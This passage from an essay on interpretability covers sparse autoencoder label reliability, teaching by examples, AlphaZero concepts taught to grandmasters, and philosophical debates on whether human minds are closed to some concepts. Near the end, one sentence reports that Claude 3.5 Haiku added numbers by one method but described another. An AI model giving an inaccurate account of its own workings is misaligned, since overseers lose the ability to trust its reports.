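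They don't show that features in general are reliable, however. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders with some parts fixed at or near random values, while the rest could still learn from the model's activations. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a standard test of labels, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test that used features to edit the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, against 0.72. So even a feature with a good label and a measurable effect may not be a unit that the model itself uses.

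In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions to test whether autoencoders would find them. In the more realistic version, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly found the directions that appeared most often. This supports the comparison with factor analysis, because the autoencoders summarized the data well using mostly the wrong directions.

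Searching through thousands of features adds another risk. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that many will seem to match any given property by chance. Suppose none of an autoencoder's 131,000 features is related to deception, and a researcher tests each with a 5% chance of a false match. About 6,550 would still pass, and the researcher could call any of them "the deception feature".

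A neutral name like "plim" stops people from assuming that a feature matches a human concept, but it still suggests that there is one thing to name. Neologism learning has the same weakness, because training produces an embedding for any set of examples, even if they have nothing in common.

Researchers have better reason to trust a new word if it works in cases it wasn't trained on. When Hewitt and colleagues trained words with a single phrasing, the words closed 101% of the gap in requests with that phrasing and 75% in requests with other phrasings. After training with more phrasings, the second figure rose to 96%. Researchers should drop a word that fails such tests. This is easier with a made-up word like "plim" than with "deception", because people may already have drawn conclusions from the familiar name.

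## Showing examples instead of giving words

Someone who coins a word like "plim" still has to teach it to other people. If no phrase defines the word, people usually teach it by showing examples of what it applies to, which philosophers call ostensive definition. Researchers already do something similar when they display the texts that activate a feature.

### Where definitions run out

A dictionary defines words using other words. Since it has a limited number of them, anyone who keeps looking up the words in each definition eventually comes back to one they have already looked up. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) describes every dictionary as circular at some level, and says a definition can teach a new meaning only to someone who already knows enough others. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990.

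Harnad's group has estimated how many words a person must learn in some other way before they can learn the rest from a dictionary. They treat a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. Suppose a tiny dictionary defines "large" as "big", "big" as "large", "huge" as "very big" and "enormous" as "huge". Someone who learns "big" from examples can work out the other three. Learning "huge" from examples wouldn't help with "big" and "large", because they define each other. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) proves that a set of words is enough if it includes at least one word from every such loop.

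Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, applied this to four English dictionaries. They repeatedly removed words that weren't used to define any remaining word, until no such words were left. They then searched the remaining words, called the kernel, for the smallest set whose removal would break every loop of definitions.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest set |
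|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The smallest set contains between 1% and 2% of the words in each dictionary, and many different sets of that size would work. These figures are approximate because Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues ignored word order and grammatical words, kept only the most common meaning of each word, and settled for nearly the smallest sets in the two larger dictionaries. They also assumed that every definition teaches its word, although Wittgenstein could have found games that a dictionary's definition of "game" leaves out. The table therefore shows how few words a learner needs to read all the definitions, and they would need more to use every word correctly.

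Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues agree with Katz that anything people can say in one language they can say in any other, but they make an exception for words that stand for new sensations. Someone who has never seen ochre can't learn what it looks like from a description, so a teacher has to point to things that are ochre and things that aren't. If a model's feature stands for something equally unfamiliar, examples may be the only way to teach it.

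### What pointing leaves open

Wittgenstein thought people could misunderstand any ostensive definition. Suppose someone points to two nuts and says, "That is called 'two'." A learner might think "two" names this particular group of nuts. Saying "This number is called 'two'" helps only if the learner already knows what a number is. Likewise, holding up a chess piece and saying "This is the king" teaches the word only to someone who already knows what a piece in a game is.

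In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist studying a language that no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist will naturally write down "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing again doesn't help, since anyone who points to a rabbit also points to its parts. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but would first have to translate "same", and a different translation of "same" could make up for a wrong translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that no evidence about the speakers' behavior could settle which translation is right.

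Quine's problem hardly affects the scoring of labels, because "rabbits" and "undetached rabbit parts" fit the same texts and would get the same score. Wittgenstein's problem is more serious in practice, because different interpretations of the same examples lead to different predictions. Someone who sees three hotel reviews that activate the concession feature might think it responds to hotels, to the word "but" or to mild praise.

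Highlighting the words on which a feature is active doesn't always show what the feature represents. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a feature that was active on references to things the text had already mentioned. A display might highlight "the hotel", but those two words don't show that the hotel was mentioned earlier. The paper's method therefore also traces which tokens contributed most to the activation.

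### How a few examples can be enough

Despite these problems, children learn thousands of words, often from a handful of examples. They can do this partly because they start with useful expectations, such as that a new word probably names a whole object and not one of its parts. The examples are also more informative than they look, according to a principle the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in the late 1990s.

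Tenenbaum asked people to guess a rule from a few numbers between 1 and 100. Suppose a program draws three at random from a hidden category and shows 30, 60 and 80. The category could be the multiples of ten, or it could be all the numbers from 1 to 100. Both fit, but if it were all the numbers, it would be a strange coincidence that the program drew three multiples of ten. If each member of a category is equally likely to come up, then for *n* examples

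P(examples | category) = (1 ÷ number of members)ⁿ

There are 10 multiples of ten from 1 to 100, so the probability of drawing three particular examples from them at random, with repeats allowed, is 1 in 1,000. For all 100 numbers it is 1 in 1,000,000. If the learner thought both categories equally likely at the start, the smaller one is now 1,000 times as likely as the larger. After a single example it would be only 10 times as likely. Tenenbaum called this the size principle.

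Prior expectations still matter. "Multiples of ten except 50" has nine members, so it fits the three examples slightly better than "multiples of ten". People reject it because it seems unlikely before they see any examples. Similarly, learners may never consider Quine's undetached rabbit parts.

Fei Xu and Tenenbaum tested the principle on word learning in 2007. When they showed adults and young children one Dalmatian and called it by a made-up word such as "fep", people often applied the word to other dogs too. When people saw three Dalmatians, they mostly applied it only to Dalmatians. In another experiment, people took into account how the examples had been selected. They narrowed the meaning when a teacher chose the examples, but much less when they chose the extra examples themselves. Other psychologists later doubted the basic effect because it seemed to depend on showing the examples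 all at once. Molly Lewis and Michael Frank ran 12 experiments with 600 people and reported in 2018 that the effect didn't depend on this, although the order of the trials made a difference.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

A typical display shows the texts on which a feature is most active. *Circuit Insights* notes that most earlier methods for writing labels also focused on these texts. But they aren't a random sample, so the size principle doesn't apply to them.

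Suppose the concession feature is active on 100 excerpts, of which 10 are hotel reviews, and responds most strongly to those 10. A reader sees three hotel reviews and wonders whether the feature covers only concessions in hotel reviews or concessions in general. The table shows how likely those three examples are in each case.

| How the display picks three excerpts | If the feature covers only hotel reviews | If the feature covers all concessions |
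|---|---|---|
| At random | Certain | About 1 in 1,000 |
| The three strongest | Certain | Certain |

With a random sample, the reader could be fairly sure that the feature covers only hotel reviews, but the three strongest examples would look the same whether or not it did, so they are no evidence on this question. A reader who doesn't know or forgets how the examples were selected will be far too confident.

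*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) shows how badly examples can mislead. In one set of texts, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 of BERT, an influential early language model, seemed to be about the meanings of song titles. Among 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, those that most activated the neuron had nothing to do with song titles. Many neurons showed a clear pattern within each dataset, but the pattern differed between datasets.

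Bolukbasi and colleagues blamed the geometry of BERT's activations and the narrow slice of possible English sentences that each dataset covers. Someone with a map of Italy might conclude that the most northerly towns have mountains in common, while someone with a map of Norway might conclude that they have fishing harbours. Both patterns would be real, but neither person would have learned what "north" means. The researchers recommended using several datasets. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compares features across four collections of text and reports that choices in the labelling procedure account for most of the variation in label scores.

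Paulo and colleagues point out that when a label is written only from strong examples and misses the weaker responses, a test that also uses only strong examples won't detect the failure. Their own tests took ten excerpts from each tenth of the activation range.

The same kind of sampling can also improve the labels. If we divide the 100 excerpts into four equal groups by strength and draw five from each, only about two of the 20 will be hotel reviews, and the reader will see that the feature covers much more. *DECODE* (2026) samples this way, while *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds up to ten of the strongest examples to five from each quarter. *FADE* (2025) draws from the 1,000 texts with the strongest responses, which reduces the influence of outliers. But those are only the top 0.001% of its texts, and it notes that more complex sampling can give better results.

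A broader sample still won't show where the concept stops. If most concessions contain the word "but", 20 of them could leave the reader thinking that the feature responds to "but". Random texts that don't activate the feature, such as recipes, wouldn't correct that mistake. "I wanted to stay at the hotel, but it was full" would correct it, because it contains the word and the feature stays inactive. In 1970, the computer scientist Patrick Winston used such near misses to teach a program the concept of an arch. *Massive Activations* uses similar cases to test finished labels, but they should help the explainer too.

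### Examples compared with words

Even well-chosen examples may be worse than a good phrase. In *Show or tell?* (2023), Theodore Sumers and colleagues had people teach one another made-up concepts, either in words or by pointing out objects that did or didn't belong. In an experiment with 416 participants, words worked better for complex concepts. The researchers suspected this was because words can refer directly to properties like colour and shape, whereas learners have to infer the relevant property from examples. In a second experiment, with 568 participants, they removed those properties from the teachers' screens. Teaching by words became much worse, while teaching by examples hardly changed.

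Researchers who label features are often in the same position as the teachers in the second experiment. If they already know which property matters, they can usually teach it faster with a phrase. If they don't, examples remain useful even when their phrase is wrong.

People can learn a good deal from examples alone. In 2021 Judy Borowski and colleagues showed people photographs that strongly activated part of an image-recognition network, then asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. People were right 92% of the time, compared with 82% when they had instead seen artificial images designed to activate it. The choice was fairly easy, though, because one new photograph activated it very strongly and the other very weakly. When a model is given the examples, as in the neologism experiments, a larger model learns much more from the same few examples than a small one.

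### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have and used examples to try to teach them to four of the world's best players. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that looks ahead along promising lines of play.

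They began by comparing positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. For each group, they counted how many independent directions the network's activations covered. AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions in layer 19 and 6,771 in layer 23, while the grandmasters' games covered 7,857 and 6,544. They took this as a sign that AlphaZero's games might contain something the grandmasters' games lacked, and searched those two layers for it.

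To find a concept, they went through three steps:

1. They picked a position where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. A concept that settles such a position is likely to be one the program learned late.
2. They took the line of play that the search preferred and several lines that it rejected, which branched off at the start or a few moves later. They ignored pairs that the program rated about equally.
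3. They looked for a direction in the activations that separated the preferred line from the rejected ones at every move.

If *v* is the direction and *z* is the activation at move *t*, the requirement is

*v* · *z*(preferred line, *t*) > *v* · *z*(rejected line, *t*)

Many directions could satisfy this, so they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which leaves most of its entries at or near zero. If the program preferred a line because it avoided something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. A position then counts as an example of the concept if the same inequalities hold for the lines starting from it.

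Most of the candidate concepts were useless, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn from examples. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version less than 20% of the time, trained it on some of a concept's positions, and tested it on others. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less, so the earlier version was learning more than general chess skill. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

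The second filter was for novelty. They tried to rebuild each direction from the directions most typical of AlphaZero's games, and then from those most typical of human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates. The filter is only a proxy for novelty, because a concept could fit AlphaZero's games better than human games even if some player had already thought of it.

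The four players had all been world champions. Each had to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. The players then studied the same positions alongside the continuations AlphaZero would have chosen. Finally, they had to find the best move in new positions from the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which positions came before the teaching and which came after. They gave no verbal explanations and didn't say which positions belonged together.

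| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.)

All four improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 of a puzzle per concept, which the researchers call statistically significant. A cruder check gives weaker evidence, since at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18 if rises and falls were equally likely.

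The positions were hard even for these players. In one, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen, the strongest piece, for a bishop and a knight some moves later. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

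This plan is easy to explain in words, but the researchers found it much harder to say what it had in common with the other positions for the same concept. They suggested that the concept involves using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. That describes a great deal of good chess, just as "contrast between opinions" fits far more than the concession feature. They admit that their explanation may not fully capture the concept. The player who studied it still improved from zero to two correct answers out of four.

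It is less clear what the players learned. There was no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the four may have learned only to expect surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They think it is unlikely to affect top players much, since they look for surprising moves anyway, but they didn't test it. The positions also weren't labelled by concept, which strengthens the doubt, because a player who doesn't know which positions go together may find it easier to pick up AlphaZero's general style than three separate concepts. The study had only four players and about four test positions per concept, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

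In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied another chess program, a language-model-style network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in its deeper layers. The deeper layers might use new concepts, or they might represent the human ones in a form that the researchers' tests couldn't detect.

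### Go players after AlphaGo

There is far more evidence about human learners from Go, though not from controlled experiments. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, professionals could study its moves. From October 2017, free programs such as Leela Zero also showed them how a game might continue and how each move would change the chance of winning. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) used this sequence to compare the two kinds of teaching. It measured how much each of 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals reduced the player's chance of winning compared with Leela Zero's choice. The average was about 3.5 percentage points.

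AlphaGo's games did little to improve the quality of players' moves, but the moves clearly improved after the open programs came out. Professionals who were doing military service and couldn't use the programs didn't improve. Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn more from a program's reasoning than from its actions alone. The result supports teaching with more than bare examples, but the programs' "reasoning" consisted of moves and percentages, with no verbal explanation. The open programs also gave players an unlimited supply of examples, so the amount of material may have mattered as much as its kind.

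Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar improvement in 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019. Before the open programs, a player's move was on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the best move. Afterwards this gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 31%. Players also chose the program's favourite move more often and made fewer large mistakes. They weren't allowed to use the programs during matches, so they must have learned something from them.

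The Go players may mostly have memorised good moves. In both studies, they improved most early in the game, where similar positions come up often. Shin and colleagues found no improvement between moves 51 and 140, where memorised sequences are less useful. A player who had grasped a new general idea might be expected to improve there too, unless the idea applied only to openings. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Lee Sedol believes rote imitation has replaced the art of Go.

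There is some evidence against that view. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) covers 5.8 million decisions by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. According to Scientific American, new moves contributed less to good decisions on average than familiar ones before AlphaGo but more afterwards, and memorisation doesn't fully account for the improvement. Even so, openings may have changed less than players think. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games played since 1600 and found that AI had only a modest and short-lived effect on the distribution of opening moves. But the study covered only the first two moves, and much of what players learned from AI could have come later in the game.

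With an open chess program, a player can try a different move and immediately see how the evaluation changes. Schut and colleagues suggest letting future chess players query AlphaZero in the same way. Researchers can similarly test a feature by changing a few words of an excerpt and checking whether the feature still activates. For example, "The hotel is overpriced, I grant you, but nobody who stays there regrets it" activates the concession feature. If replacing "nobody who stays there regrets it" with "the station is nearby" stops the activation, the reader has a near miss that a display of the strongest examples would leave out.

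## Concepts that human minds might be unable to form

The chess and Go players learned from programs that played much better than they did. But there may be concepts that people can't be taught because human minds can't form them. A dog can't be taught what an electron is, and human brains also evolved, so they may have similar limits.

### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they can't. A mystery for people could be a problem for another species. Chomsky (2020) expects mysteries to exist because the properties that let a mind understand some things should also keep it from understanding others. For example, he has long argued that children can learn a language from little evidence because they are born expecting certain kinds of grammar. The same expectations would make other kinds of grammar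 hard or impossible for them to learn.

Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" for such limits in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons still exist. In *Mysterianism Revisited* (2014), McGinn recalls that Jerry Fodor had already spoken of "epistemic boundedness". Thomas Nagel defended a similar view in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), where he imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They couldn't understand Maxwell's equations, although the equations would still describe electricity in their world. Nagel thought that other creatures could similarly understand things that we can't.

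McGinn's main example is consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experiences, and argues that people can't form a concept of this property. People can learn about their experiences through introspection, but not about how those experiences depend on the brain. They can learn about cells and signals by studying the brain, but McGinn thinks nothing of this kind could explain an experience.

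McGinn also considers bats, which navigate by listening for echoes. People can't conceive of what this is like for a bat, just as someone born blind can't conceive of what it is like to see red. A full theory of how brains produce consciousness would explain the bat's experiences, and McGinn thinks anyone who understood it would know what those experiences are like. If people can't know that, they can't understand the theory either. It is doubtful that understanding the theory would require this knowledge, because a theory might identify the bat's experiences by their causes and effects without conveying what they are like. McGinn calls the long failure to explain consciousness "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

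### Having a theory without grasping it

People can represent something without being able to explain it. For example, they can state that consciousness depends on the brain, even if they never find out why. McGinn allows for this when he imagines a mind that can form concepts only of what it perceives. It couldn't have the concept of an atom, but it might still be puzzled by things that only atoms explain. Hofweber finds it unclear whether the limit McGinn proposes is on what people can represent or on what they can understand.

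Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing two kinds of closure. People are representationally closed to a property if they can't in principle produce a true theory of it, and psychologically closed to a theory if they can't grasp it intuitively. A false theory can make sense to people, as Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy does, and people could have a true theory that never makes sense to them. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence, which is mostly about how baffling consciousness seems, supports psychological closure at most.

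Gravity shows how a theory can be useful before it makes sense. According to Newton's law, two bodies attract each other with the force

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ ÷ *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Many scientists of the time believed that bodies could affect each other only by contact, so a pull across empty space seemed absurd to them, and to Newton as well. In *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009), Chomsky takes the title from David Hume's remark that Newton had removed the veil from some of nature's mysteries but restored its "ultimate secrets" to obscurity. Even so, anyone who found gravity unintelligible could use the formula to calculate the orbit of a planet.

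A researcher with an accurate four-hundred-page label for a feature could predict the feature's responses without an intuitive grasp of the concept.

### Hofweber's case for facts beyond us

Hofweber asks the more radical question of whether there are facts that people can't even represent. Besides the counting argument, he gives three reasons to expect such facts.

One argument that human minds may be unable to form some concepts is that they evolved to deal with medium-sized, fairly stable objects, such as things to eat or avoid. The very small is nothing like this, and other parts of reality may be stranger still. But physicists did find ways to describe the very small, which counts against this argument. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) questions how much such successes prove, since people ultimately formulate their mathematics in human language, which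 may be limited too.

An analogy with honeybees also suggests that there are facts humans can't represent. A bee can represent where the nectar is, but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. We can imagine gods or aliens who surpass us as we surpass bees, and who could give examples of facts that we can't represent. The analogy works even if no such beings exist, because the facts would be there anyway. Hofweber admits that bees may not have concepts at all. If so, the difference between bees and people could be that people have an open-ended language, and there might be no comparable step above that. Nagel's nine-year-olds make a better comparison because they have concepts and a language.

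Hofweber's third reason, and probably his strongest, is that a perfect match between the facts and what people can represent would need an explanation, because it would be remarkable if the two coincided by chance. The world's influence on our minds can explain why we are often right, but not why we could represent every fact. The match would be unsurprising if our minds had created the world, but electrons existed long before people did.

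To explain what a fact beyond us might be like, Hofweber considers how a simple sentence can fail to state a fact. It might lack a name for some object or a word for some property, or it might have the wrong structure. Someone whose language had only sentences like "The bridge is closed" and "The river is high" couldn't say that the bridge is closed *because* the river is high. Hofweber (2021), in *Why Our Natural Languages Are Ideal Languages for Metaphysics*, calls a fact structurally ineffable if representing it would take a form of thought that people don't have, just as this speaker doesn't have sentences with "because".

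If there are such facts, it is odd that people never seem to run into them. Hofweber explains this with an analogy from arithmetic. Suppose someone knows only the integers and can only add, subtract and multiply. Every calculation gives another integer, so the person would naturally conclude that there are no other numbers, although there are infinitely many fractions between any two integers. Similarly, when people ask for the cause of something they can represent, they may always be led to something else they can represent. Katz's observation that speakers almost always find a sentence for their thoughts is therefore weak evidence that language can express everything, because we would expect it whether or not language can.

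### Why there may be nothing beyond us

Hofweber nevertheless accepts the effability thesis, that people can in principle think and state every fact. His reason is his internalism, which he also uses against the counting argument. On this view, "every fact" is shorthand for a long list of the claims we can express.

Hofweber supports this view with evidence about English. If Ana needs an assistant, it follows that she needs something, even if there is no particular person she needs. So "something" doesn't always refer to a particular thing. If talk about facts also works this way, facts aren't a collection of things that we might capture only in part, and there is no match between facts and our minds that needs explaining. On this view, aliens could have better spaceships than ours but couldn't represent more facts, and any of their writing that was untranslatable in principle would have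 no content. Hofweber notes that Davidson came to a similar conclusion from a theory of meaning.

Hofweber calls the resulting view conceptual idealism. It holds that the range of claims that could be true or false depends on us, though which of them are true generally does not.

Hofweber compares his critics' suspicion to the case of a man who says he owns everything, then explains that "everything" means only his own things. He replies that internalism doesn't restrict "everything" in this way because, according to internalism, there is no larger collection of facts to leave out. But Nagel's nine-year-olds could apparently give the same argument. In their language, "every fact" would be shorthand for the claims they can express, so they would conclude that no fact is beyond them. We would disagree, because we know Maxwell's equations. If the argument works equally well for anyone, however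 limited, it offers little reassurance about our own limits.

Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, argues that the idea of a structurally ineffable truth is incoherent. In its widest sense, the word "thing" applies to anything we can talk about, including numbers, events and sentences. For something to be a thing in this sense, there must be truths about it in subject–predicate form, such as "Seven is odd". She argues that a structurally ineffable truth couldn't be about any familiar kind of thing, partly because speakers of a language that contained it would have to be able to infer it from truths we can state, or infer such truths from it. It would therefore have to be about something so alien that even the word "thing" didn't apply. But anyone who claims there are such truths is treating what they are about as a thing, so the claim is self-defeating.

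The first step of Filcheva's argument seems the weakest. The speaker who lacks the word "because" is missing a truth about familiar things, a bridge and a river, but the truth's form puts it out of reach. She needs to show why people couldn't be missing truths in the same way. She also sets aside truths with a distinctively mathematical structure, which may be the most important ones for describing a neural network.

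The philosopher A. W. Moore also denies that there are ineffable truths, in *Ineffability and Religion*, but his standard is easier to meet. A truth counts as effable if it follows from something that could be said in a possible language that some finite being could understand. That being doesn't have to be human, so people could still be unable to grasp some truths that are effable by this standard. Moore thinks the ineffable is a kind of knowledge that is neither true nor false, such as knowing what it is for something to be green. Such knowledge is close to Ryle's knowing how.

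### Universal minds and minds with tools

The physicist David Deutsch uses an idea from computer science to reject closure. A universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people are universal in a similar way and can in principle understand any explanation. Aliens or machines might think faster or remember more, but people can make up for both with technology. If he is right, any fact that seems beyond us is only de facto ineffable, like the distances between grains of sand.

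Carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it. A person could in principle work through a language model's calculations by hand. Llama 3.1 70B needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight to process a token, which is about 140 billion steps, or more than 4,400 years at one step a second. The person would end up with the right output but might not have learned any of the model's concepts. John Searle used a similar case, the "Chinese room", in 1980 to argue that following a program isn't enough for understanding. Deutsch doesn't claim that rote calculation is understanding, but his conclusion requires that a human mind can acquire any way of thinking. That doesn't follow from the universality of computers, because a mind can't install a new program as a laptop can.

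People don't have to think with their brains alone, however. In a 2020 paper with the physicist Taner Edis, Vlerick and Boudry argued that people can get past many of their inborn limits with the help of things like notation, instruments, metaphors and other people. Nobody can picture a space with 4,096 dimensions, for example. But anyone who knows some algebra can find the distance between two activations *x* and *y* in that space:

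distance = √((*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + … + (*x*₄₀₉₆ − *y*₄₀₉₆)²)

This reply works against representational closure but less well against psychological closure, because people who use the formula still can't picture the space. It also raises the question of which tools count as part of a person's mind. If a language model counts, a researcher who has to ask the model whether each text is "plim" already has the concept, and hardly anything a model can represent would be closed to its users. But that wouldn't help a researcher who wants to check the model.

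### Katz's superhuman speakers

According to Enos, Katz accepted that some thoughts might be beyond people but held that cleverer creatures could still express them in English. This is consistent with the effability principle, which concerns what a language contains, because the sentence would exist even though human readers would not understand it.

Nested clauses cause this kind of failure on a small scale. "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, yet most people need time to work out that the dog chased the cat and the cat bit the rat. A creature with a better memory could easily read much longer sentences of this kind.

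But this only accounts for thoughts that are too complex for us. If a sentence combines familiar words by familiar rules, people could work it out with enough time and memory, so the thought it expresses would be de facto ineffable at most. If a thought requires a concept that people can't form, no combination of words they understand will express it, and the creature would have to add a new word. People could repeat the word, and perhaps use it to refer to the right thing, as Putnam did with "elm", but it is hard to see why it should count as English if no human speaker of English could ever understand it. Katz later regarded languages as abstract objects, which may make this easier to accept, but then a language could contain sentences that none of its human speakers could learn to understand.

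Enos also points out that Katz's arguments don't cover such thoughts. Katz expected human language to suit human thinking, which is no reason to expect it to suit the thinking of cleverer creatures. Even if the principle holds for those creatures, it guarantees only that every feature has an accurate English description, not that any researcher could understand the description.

### A test by teaching

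Hofweber uses what he calls the incommunicability test to explain what it would mean for a truth to be beyond us in principle. Suppose a creature can represent some truth, has mastered our language and can talk to us about other things. If it couldn't communicate this truth to us, however hard it tried, the truth would be ineffable for us. Hofweber intended this as a thought experiment, but researchers could run it as a real one if they had an AI system that speaks fluent English and uses a concept that people lack. They would then see whether the system could teach them the concept.

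Researchers would first have to decide what counts as learning a concept. Hofweber allows that aliens could lend us names for objects we couldn't otherwise refer to, and he suggests that borrowing a word for a property might be enough to represent the property, even if we didn't understand it. Researchers can already borrow a word like "plim". A more useful test is whether people can apply the concept to new cases without asking the system. This tests for cognitive closure rather than ineffability in Hofweber's sense, since people might be able to state a fact with a borrowed word and still fail the test.

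A failure could have several causes other than a limit of the human mind:

| Possible cause | How researchers could check |
|---|---|
| The lesson is too long | Give people more time and see whether they are still improving |
| They lack the background | Choose experts and first teach them any other concepts the lesson relies on |
| The system teaches badly | Give the same lesson to a weaker AI model and see whether it learns |
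| There is no single concept to teach | Test whether the system itself applies the concept consistently to new cases |

The third check matters because a system can have a skill without being able to describe it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added numbers by one method and described another. But the check isn't conclusive, because a lesson can work on a model for reasons that don't apply to people. The word "lack" made Gemma's answers shorter, although it would tell a person little about being brief.

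A lack of background knowledge may be the hardest cause to rule out. Someone who has never learned algebra can't follow an explanation of Maxwell's equations, but that doesn't mean the equations are beyond human minds. Only years of lessons would distinguish this person from one of Nagel's nine-year-olds. As with paraphrases, a single success would settle the question, but failures wouldn't. Like the gap in Nez Perce, failures would be more convincing if researchers could also explain them, for example by showing that the concept depends on more properties than people can keep track of at once.

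No system described so far clearly has a concept that people are unable to form. AlphaZero came closest to having concepts that people lacked, but it has no language, and the grandmasters seem to have learned something from its examples anyway. Language models can talk, but their most impressive discoveries don't appear to be beyond people in principle. Researchers at Anthropic could read and confirm Claude's five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem. Nobody has absorbed the whole computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge wrote with Claude, but its length is enough to explain that. Each line is in a formal language that people designed and can read, so the proof is at most de facto ineffable, and an outline of its argument already exists.

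Language models also learned most of their concepts from human writing, which makes it more likely that people can learn those concepts from them. Systems trained without human examples are more likely to have concepts that people can't form, but they usually can't explain them. Researchers could have a language model study AlphaZero's internal concepts, test explanations of them on weaker chess programs, and then teach them to grandmasters with both words and examples. If the programs learned a concept and the grandmasters didn't, even after long study, that would be the first real evidence of a concept that human minds can't form.
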